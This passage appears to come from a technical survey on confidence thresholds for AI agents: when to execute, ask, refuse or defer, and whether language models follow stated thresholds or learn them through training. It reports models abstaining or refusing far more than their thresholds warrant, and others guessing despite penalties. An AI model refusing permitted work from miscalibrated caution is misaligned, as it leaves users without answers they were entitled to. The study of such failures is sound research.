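| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
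| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate estimates the probability of each condition and picks the response with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise unsafe. Executing it then costs $20(1-p)$ on average, asking costs $p+2(1-p)$, and refusing costs $4p$. The robot should execute if $p$ is above 18/19, or about 0.95, refuse if $p$ is below 2/5, and ask in between. If the instruction is ambiguous when it isn't clear, the threshold for executing drops to 5/6, or about 0.83, and refusing is never the best choice. So the robot should execute an instruction that is 90% likely to be clear if it would otherwise be ambiguous, but ask first if it would otherwise be unsafe.

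In the cost table, raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 moves the execution cut-off from about 0.95 to 0.99 but does not change the refusal cut-off, so the robot asks more questions without refusing more often. In general, a question is worthwhile if its cost plus the expected cost of the decision that follows the answer is lower than the cost of the better immediate choice.

Derner fitted the gate on 432 labelled household instructions and tested it with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On 441 new household instructions, the gate's average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.83 when the models chose a response directly. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household set and two new settings. The models choosing directly executed an unsafe instruction only once in 852 decisions, so almost all of the reduction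 in cost came from avoiding other mistakes. The gate also made more false rejections, executing 72% of the clear household instructions against 92% for direct choice, and it used eleven model responses per decision instead of one.

A threshold can't sort cases more finely than the score does. Derner also tried a simpler gate that used only the votes from ten sampled answers. The samples were unanimous on 74–98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model and settings. A single fitted number, which sets how much probability to leave for conditions with no votes, determined whether the robot executed instructions with ten votes for "clear". In two of the six configurations, this number was slightly too high, and the gate never executed a clear instruction in any test. On other researchers' smart-home instructions, its cost was 0.49 per instruction in both of those configurations.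 The full gate, which added graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, had costs of 0.13 and 0.09. With a coarse score, moving the threshold may have no effect at first and then change the outcome for most cases at once.

### Limits that no confidence overrides

For very damaging actions, the cost rule sets a threshold too high for operators to check. If an error is as bad as 10,000 reviews, the threshold is 0.9999. To be 95% sure that decisions at that level are right at least 99.99% of the time, an operator would need about 30,000 labelled decisions with no errors. Developers can instead set hard limits by type of action.

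In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise computer-using agents, developers label each action in advance. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval, while those that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, go ahead without it. A judge model examines only the remaining actions, such as clicking a button, which may or may not be reversible. *PhoneHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, similarly divides tasks into those that are safe to complete, those that need confirmation first and those that an agent should never do automatically. It checks what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because an agent can write a refusal and still have changed something.

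A hard limit on a type of action falsely rejects every correct action of that type. Suppose 50 of the 600 requests at 0.98 are of a restricted type. Reviewing all 50 stops one error on average and holds back 49 correct decisions, so it is worthwhile only if an error is worse than 50 reviews. This calculation assumes the score is accurate, but a hard limit is most useful when the score is badly wrong.

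### Comparing the agent with another decider

A threshold on the agent's confidence ignores how well the other decider would do on the same case. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to compare the two. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule for a single expert. For a case $x$ with right answer $y$, where the expert would answer $m$, the system should defer when

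$$P(m=y\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

The threshold is therefore the expert's chance of being right on that case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts, the system compares itself with the one most accurate on the case.

This can reverse the usual advice to pass on the hardest cases. In the running example, suppose an expert is right on 97% of the middle group but only 55% of the bottom group, where the agent is right 60% of the time. The results, counting the expert's errors too, are:

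| Requests deferred | Total errors |
|---|---|
| None | 97 |
| Bottom group (threshold 0.80) | 104.5 |
| Middle and bottom groups (threshold 0.95) | 87 |
| Middle group only | 79.5 |

The best policy defers the middle group and keeps the least confident one, which no single confidence threshold can do.

To learn such a policy, the system needs training cases that include both the right answer and the expert's answer. A common method adds "defer" as an extra class and rewards it on the cases the expert got right. The system then defers when that class scores at least as high as every ordinary answer. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a simpler comparison for a model that is already trained, in which the system estimates the expert's confidence from the input and defers if it exceeds the model's own. Under this rule, an overconfident expert would receive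 too many cases.

An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If those were a radiologist's chances of being right on a particular scan, a system that is 77% confident should defer to the radiologist in the early morning but decide for itself in the late morning, because the threshold has changed even though the scan and the stakes are the same.

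### Setting an error rate instead of costs

Costs are sometimes hard to state. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that errors and rejections may have different physical units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of putting a price on disengaging an autopilot. An operator can instead choose the highest tolerable error rate among accepted cases and maximize coverage, the share of cases accepted. If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, the operator can fix coverage and minimize errors among the accepted cases.

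Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and, if necessary, chooses at random among cases exactly on it. For the 1,000 requests, a 3% target lets the agent act on all of the top group and a random 34% of the middle group. The borderline cases have a confidence of 0.90, so this target implies that one error is as bad as ten reviews.

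Under a target for the average error rate, whether the agent acts on a request depends partly on the mix of other requests. If the number of requests in the top group doubled, the same 3% target would let the agent act on 69% of the middle group, although those requests would be no safer than before. An average error rate also weights all errors equally, so an operator whose requests differ in stakes needs a separate target for each level of stakes.

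A further problem is that the operator sees the error rate only on a labelled sample, and the true rate may be higher. A score's ability to rank errors does not settle this, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method of 2017 certifies a threshold from $m$ labelled cases as follows:

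1. Sort the cases by score and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted cases, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Find an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving
$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil},$$
where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails.
4. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
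5. Repeat for $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps and return the last threshold with its bound.

The method divides $\delta$ by the number of steps because it tests several thresholds on the same sample. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled pictures and a $\delta$ of 0.001. With a 1% target error rate, the system answered 78.6% of new cases and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes a similar approach to language-model answers, using an upper confidence bound to find the most permissive threshold that meets the target.

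Certifying a dynamic threshold takes a lot of labelled data. Suppose 3,000 labelled cases pass a single threshold and 60 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, and its 95% upper bound is about 2.5%. If the operator splits the sample evenly among ten action types, each type has 300 accepted cases and 6 errors, and its bound rises to about 3.9%. A guarantee that covers all ten types at once would be looser still. Pooling types with similar stakes and reliability keeps the bounds tighter.

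### Inputs unlike the training data

Both the cost rule and the certificate can fail when new cases differ from those used to train or calibrate the system. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of neural network almost always gives high confidence to inputs far from its training data.

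The fault can occur even when the classifier's probabilities are perfect for familiar inputs. Suppose a classifier's only categories are cat and dog. The true probabilities are 90% cat and 10% dog for one picture, and 9% cat, 1% dog and 90% fox for another. The classifier rescales the cat and dog probabilities to add up to 1, so it reports 90% cat both times. Its answer is right for 90% of pictures like the first and 9% of pictures like the second, and no threshold on the score can separate them.

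Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule that takes unfamiliarity into account. Let $r(x)$ be how many times more likely the input is among unfamiliar cases than among familiar ones. If rejecting a familiar input costs $c_{\text{in}}$, accepting an unfamiliar one costs $c_{\text{out}}$, and misclassifying a familiar one costs $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$, the confidence threshold is

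$$\tau(x)=1-\frac{c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}\,r(x)}{1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}}.$$

When $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are both 0.05, the threshold is 0.94 for an input that could only be familiar and 0.97 when $r(x)$ is 0.5. When $r(x)$ exceeds 1, no confidence is high enough. When $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. Estimating $r(x)$ is difficult because the operator rarely has examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues propose one method that uses only familiar data and another that adds a sample containing both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

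A few confident errors can outweigh the savings from a well-chosen threshold. If the agent in the running example also received 50 unfamiliar requests and decided each one wrongly with a confidence of 0.98, then at a cost of 20 per error, they would add 1,000 to the day's original total of 640.

Such errors also occur in practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested image models on Earth-observation tasks and found that, under shifts in the data, confident errors made up 9.9% of test samples, averaged over 15 models. Deferring the least confident cases did not catch these errors, because the models were confident in them. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), models became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the shift grew, and temperature scaling did not correct this.

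Certificates stop holding for the same reason. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examined a gate for a dataset that included requests outside the system's scope. When these made up 30% of the traffic, the old policy's selective accuracy fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration cases to match the exact new mix restored it to 93.5%, but with only 45.5% coverage. When the inputs looked the same and only the right answers changed, reweighting had no difference in the inputs to correct for. With a 5% change of that kind, recalibrating with new labels brought selective accuracy back to 91.3% but cut coverage by about half. At 10%, the recalibrated gate abstained on every case.

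Stricter error targets can also make a gate reject every input. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) certified thresholds for two small language models on familiar data, then tested them in nine shifted environments. With a 5% error target, most runs produced no certifiable threshold, and average coverage on the shifted inputs was 0.0% for one model and 1.4% for the other. With a 10% target, gates based on conformal prediction sets answered 54% and 74% of those inputs, but 24.5% and 12.1% of the answers were wrong.

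## Whether language models follow a threshold they are given

The simplest way to apply a threshold is to write it into the prompt and let the model judge whether its answer meets it. The operator then needs no separate score and can change the threshold by editing one number. For this to work, the model has to estimate how likely it is to be right, compare that estimate with the threshold, and act on the result. In experiments, a model's confidence influences whether it answers, but the number in the prompt often has a weak effect or the wrong one.

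### What a model does when it may abstain

Even without instructions, a model has some level of confidence below which it tends to abstain. To find it, Kumaran and colleagues, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In one round the models had to answer. In another they could choose a fifth option to abstain, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. The researchers measured confidence in the round without abstention, so the chance to abstain could not affect it, and calibrated it with temperature scaling. Per 100 questions, the results were:

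| Model | Right when forced to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 30.0 | 13.4 | 56.6 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 41.6 | 31.2 | 27.2 | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 82.0 | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 40.1 | 16.1 | 43.8 | 68% |

A model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which it abstains half the time, according to a curve fitted to its choices. GPT-4o's errors fell from 36.3 to 13.4 per 100 questions, but its right answers also fell, from 63.7 to 30.0. Its selective accuracy, the share of its answers that were right, therefore rose only to 69.1%. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have left about 27.6 right answers and 15.8 wrong ones, so choosing which questions to skip gained GPT-4o only 2.4 right answers per 100 questions.

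GPT-4o's calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75, so it could have sorted the questions better. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold on that score with the same coverage would have kept about 36 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a selective accuracy of 82%.

One possible reason for the gap is that models also rely on a weaker signal. When the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence in words, the ratings had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60. Yet the ratings helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison on four question sets and finds the result stated in its title.

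### Changing confidence from the inside

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence of Gemma, a model whose internal activations they could edit. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which the model was confident, did the same for 25 on which it was not, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions.

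Without any change, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered differed much less, at 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. Lowering the model's confidence therefore made it much more cautious but not much better at choosing which questions to skip.

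The push could have worked by changing the model's confidence or by changing the rule that turns a given confidence into a choice. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each route, and attributed 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to the rule. This split is less certain than the effect itself because their measure of confidence includes the probability that the model assigns to the abstention option, which almost determines whether it abstains.

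### Writing a threshold into the prompt

In the last part of the experiment, the prompt stated a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. It told the model to estimate silently the probability that its answer was right, give the answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose the option for seeking advice. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve to the choices. Leaving out a term for question difficulty, it is

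$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-T_{50})/s}},\qquad T_{50}=a+bC,$$

where $T$ is the stated threshold and $C$ is the model's calibrated confidence, both in percent. $T_{50}$ is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The scale $b$ measures how much weight the model gives its confidence relative to the threshold, the shift $a$ is a general bias, and the softness $s$ measures how gradually the choice changes. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a softness close to 0.

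| Model | Scale | Shift | Softness | $T_{50}$ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of all questions when given a confidence threshold of 10%. A model that followed this threshold would have answered every question, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at every threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer once the threshold reached 46%.

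DeepSeek comes closest to the right midpoint, but its shift between answering and abstaining is the most gradual. At 80% confidence, its curve gives a 34% chance of abstaining when the threshold is 50%, and a 38% chance of answering when the threshold is 95%. The omitted difficulty term is also large for DeepSeek, so its near match at 80% may be partly luck.

In the running example of 1,000 requests, these faults would make a gate act on fewer requests and make more errors. An exact gate at 0.95 acts on 600 requests and makes 12 errors. A gate that followed GPT-4o's curve would act on about 300 and make about 15 errors, because it would hold back most of the safest group while letting some of the doubtful requests through. A gate that followed DeepSeek's curve would act on about 450 and make about 33 errors.

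The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the threshold. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The table's figures for Gemma come from the paraphrase that worked best by this measure, so an operator should not expect the same results from a first attempt at a prompt.

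The models also had little chance to work out the comparison, because they had to reply with a single number and no visible reasoning.

### Stating costs and letting the model reason

An operator may prefer to tell the model what errors and reviews cost. DiSorbo and Ju tested this in *Act or Escalate?* with eight models and records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. The model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. To separate the threshold from the model's estimate of its own accuracy, the prompt supplied an accuracy figure. For example, it might state that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved.

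With no mention of costs, the models differed widely in the supplied accuracy at which they escalated half the time. The last column shows how bad an error would have to be, under the cost rule, for each model's threshold to make sense.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
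| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite cost |

A value above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the supplied accuracy were perfect. Size does not explain the differences, because the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is far less cautious than GPT-5-nano. Replacing one model with another could change the threshold by almost 40 points even if the prompt stayed the same.

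DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy figure and measured how often each model escalated. To infer what accuracy the model believed it had, they found the supplied figure that had led to the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but the inferred figure ranged from 38 points too low on some loan cases to 27 points too high on some online comments, so no single correction to its threshold would fix both. The inferred beliefs are approximate because the method assumes that removing the figure changes only the model's belief about its accuracy and not its general caution.

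The researchers then told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They also varied whether the models reasoned at length before deciding. The share of choices that matched the cost rule was:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
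| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor stated costs helped Qwen much alone. With reasoning but no costs, its predictions improved, but it escalated less and so acted too often. With both, it had the figures and could reason about how to combine them. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini got about one choice in eight wrong, although the prompt supplied the accuracy that a model would normally have to estimate.

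### A perfect score on a number from the prompt

DiSorbo and Ju next trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost rule. Each example took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error, measured in reviews, and escalated if the result was above 1.

The trained model made the right choice 100% of the time on all four main datasets, including a film-ratings dataset not used in its training. With new wording, it made only one error, which occurred at an exact tie.

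But the model had learned to do arithmetic on a figure in the prompt, not to estimate its own reliability. When the researchers removed the figure, the model generated an unsupported one, usually between 75% and 85%, and still did the arithmetic correctly. It made the right choice about 84% of the time, because many choices do not depend on the exact figure. For instance, if one error counts as much as 50 reviews, any accuracy in that range leads to escalation. When an error counted as much as 4 reviews, the threshold was 75%, at the edge of that range, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

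### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

Instead of a threshold, a prompt can announce points for each outcome. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combined such points with a request for stated confidence and five norms, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. In their main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one loses $\beta$ and abstaining earns $\gamma$, the model should answer when

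$$p\ge\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta},$$

which here is 70%. After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess, which reveals whether the model held back a right answer or a wrong one.

On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong. A model that answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right would have got no more than about 30% wrong. Every part of the prompt affected the result. GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions when the prompt left out the points, with more errors among its answers, and only 25% when the prompt didn't ask for its confidence.

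The researchers also compared the full prompt with a threshold on stated confidence that they set to give the same coverage:

| Model | False acceptance, prompt | False acceptance, threshold | False rejection, prompt | False rejection, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 34% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% | 52% | 12% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 36% | 20% | 36% |

A good prompt can therefore sort answers about as well as a simple external threshold, and for Llama much better. It did not let the operator choose the threshold, however. Zong and colleagues changed one payoff at a time by a factor of 100 for GPT-5 mini, in a version without the norms:

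| Points for right, wrong, abstain | Confidence needed to answer | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 52% | 10% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 60% | 6% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 53% | 9% |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never answer | 22% | 32% |

A penalty 100 times as large should have stopped nearly every answer, but it had no visible effect. The model responded much more to the reward for abstaining, yet it still gave most of its right answers when abstaining would have earned 40 times as much. A prompt that describes a catastrophic error may thus leave the model's confidence threshold unchanged.

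Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also found that penalties had little effect on whether models answered. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models kept answering almost everything at high penalties. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

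### More abstention without more compliance

A model that abstains often under a strict threshold may be following the threshold or merely responding to the mention of abstention. Moon separated the two effects in November 2026. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training. The prompt told the models to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should make models abstain more, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

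Some individual choices were also inconsistent. A model that follows thresholds should never decline a question at a low threshold but answer it at a higher one. Across five thresholds, such reversals occurred on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version.

Poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers with the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two judged their own answers without being given a probability, the same rise in the threshold increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

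Stronger models seem to respond more to a stated threshold. Moon cites a case study of four frontier models that abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four still scored worse than a model that never answered.

### When a prompt is enough

A prompt can be enough if the operator wants a model to be generally more or less cautious, needs only one setting, and has measured the resulting errors on labelled cases. It then doesn't matter whether the model follows the stated threshold, because the operator chooses the prompt by its results. The operator has to repeat the measurement whenever the model or the wording changes.

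A dynamic threshold is harder to follow than a fixed one, because each new value has to produce the right change in behaviour. If the threshold moves with the stakes, or a reliable confidence score is already available, the comparison belongs in code outside the model. A reasoning model can often compare such a score with a threshold, but a line of code does so without mistakes. When an external threshold was applied to a recalibrated score, Moon's 12 versions answered 46% of questions at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7–9% at every threshold.

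An external gate guarantees only that coverage will not rise with the threshold. Its value still depends on the quality of the confidence score. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten lost fewer points at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because its stated confidence was far too high. Moon's external gate failed in a similar way when it was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the new questions and did worse than abstaining on all of them.

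None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow thresholds better. An operator can test whether a model follows them by running the same labelled cases at several stated thresholds. As the threshold rises, coverage should fall, and the model should not answer any case it declined at a lower threshold. At each setting, selective accuracy should be at least as high as the threshold. If the model fails any of these checks, the operator should have it answer every case and use an external gate to filter the answers.

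## Training one model to answer at many thresholds

Models may ignore a threshold in the prompt because their training never rewarded them for following one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests reward guessing instead. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, so a developer who trains for high scores also trains the model to guess.

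### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target $t$ along with the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the target and abstain otherwise.

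The paper lists penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The penalty of 2 is a slip, since the formula gives 3 for a target of 0.75. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by answering against its instructions.

If the test instructions include the confidence target, the same policy is best at every target, so one model could in principle get the best score on all of them. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model does better when the penalty is high and a bold one does better when it is low. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to follow any stated target "behavioral calibration".

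### One penalty, one operating point

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to use one fixed penalty for wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to training questions, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, the model gets the highest average score by answering only when its chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

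In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 0.5. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it with retrieved documents on four sets of factual questions. The model averaged 44.4 right and 18.8 wrong answers per 100 questions. The same model trained without credit for abstaining gave 52.2 right and 47.7 wrong, so the penalty prevented almost four wrong answers for each right one lost.

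Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each of several penalties. Three of their Qwen3.5-4B models had these results per 100 competition mathematics problems:

| Penalty in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | About 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 | 6.3 | About 6 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

The model trained with a penalty of 1 lost one right answer and avoided five wrong ones. Compared with that model, the one trained with a penalty of 10 lost about seven right answers for each additional error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error loses 10 points, but not if it loses 1.

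Each model therefore suits one level of stakes. On logic puzzles, a model trained with no penalty for errors averaged 0.84 points when scored without a penalty, but −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 under the same 20-point scoring penalty. The model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering entirely.

An operator can roughly approximate a dynamic threshold with several such models by querying the most cautious one first and moving to a less cautious one each time a model abstains. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five models got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong. Leaving out the least cautious model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. Both versions used about 1.5 queries per problem, but the operator has to train and store every model in the chain.

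Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to replace the separate models with one. They drew a penalty at random for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points for the separate models. A model trained only on the average penalty did slightly better, which suggests that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

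### How training can erase the target

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the instruction from Kalai and colleagues, drawing a new target between 0 and 1 for each question, and called the method Explicit Risk Thresholding. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the target, and it abstained too often even at a target of 0. They concluded that training on so many targets was too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

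He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO generates a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

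Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right and six wrong:

| | Right, $t=0.5$ | Wrong, $t=0.5$ | Right, $t=0.9$ | Wrong, $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | −1 | 1 | −9 |
| After subtracting the mean | 1.5 | −0.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

A wrong answer scores 1 point less than abstaining at a target of 0.5 and 9 points less at 0.9, but the division removes this difference. The same happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome. A right answer always scores more than abstaining, and abstaining more than a wrong answer, so the target affects only the size of the gaps. Once the division has made these gaps equal, a high target no longer pushes the model harder towards abstaining.

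When a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, its standardized advantages still depend on the target. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is −0.42 at a target of 0.1, 0.30 at 0.5 and 0.89 at 0.9. It changes sign at one-third, the share of the six answers that were right, so training favours abstention exactly when the target exceeds the model's accuracy.

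He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Groups with a single outcome, which give no signal, eventually became the most common. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 did not make the model follow the target.

### Keeping the target in the reward

RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, subtracts the mean but skips the division. The advantages then depend on the target, but the penalty becomes very large as the target approaches 1. It is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a few questions with high targets could dominate training and make it unstable.

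To limit this, RLEC multiplies all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. The expected reward for answering becomes

$$(1-t)^{b-1}(p-t),$$

which is still positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. The number $b$ therefore changes how strongly each target affects the training without changing the best policy. When $b$ is 0, the rewards are the original ones. When $b$ is 1, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, so no penalty exceeds 1.

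A high $b$ weakens the signal again. When $b$ is 1, the group with two right and six wrong answers has advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 at every target. Only groups that include an abstention then carry information about the target. RLEC therefore starts with $b$ at 0, so that the model learns to tell targets apart, and raises it steadily to 1 to stabilize later training.

### How closely the trained model follows its target

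He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions. Some of the reading questions were missing passages needed to answer them. The target was 0 for a tenth of the examples and a random value up to 0.9 for the rest. They then tested the model on eight benchmarks.

With RLEC, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, that works out to about 55 right and 26 wrong answers at the low target, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the high one. The higher target removed about 60% of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding or a fixed penalty hardly responded to the same change.

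However, 81% is well short of the 90% target. A model that answered only when it had at least a 90% chance of being right would score above 90%, because many of its answers would have a higher chance than that. An operator who relied on the target would get almost twice as many wrong answers as expected.

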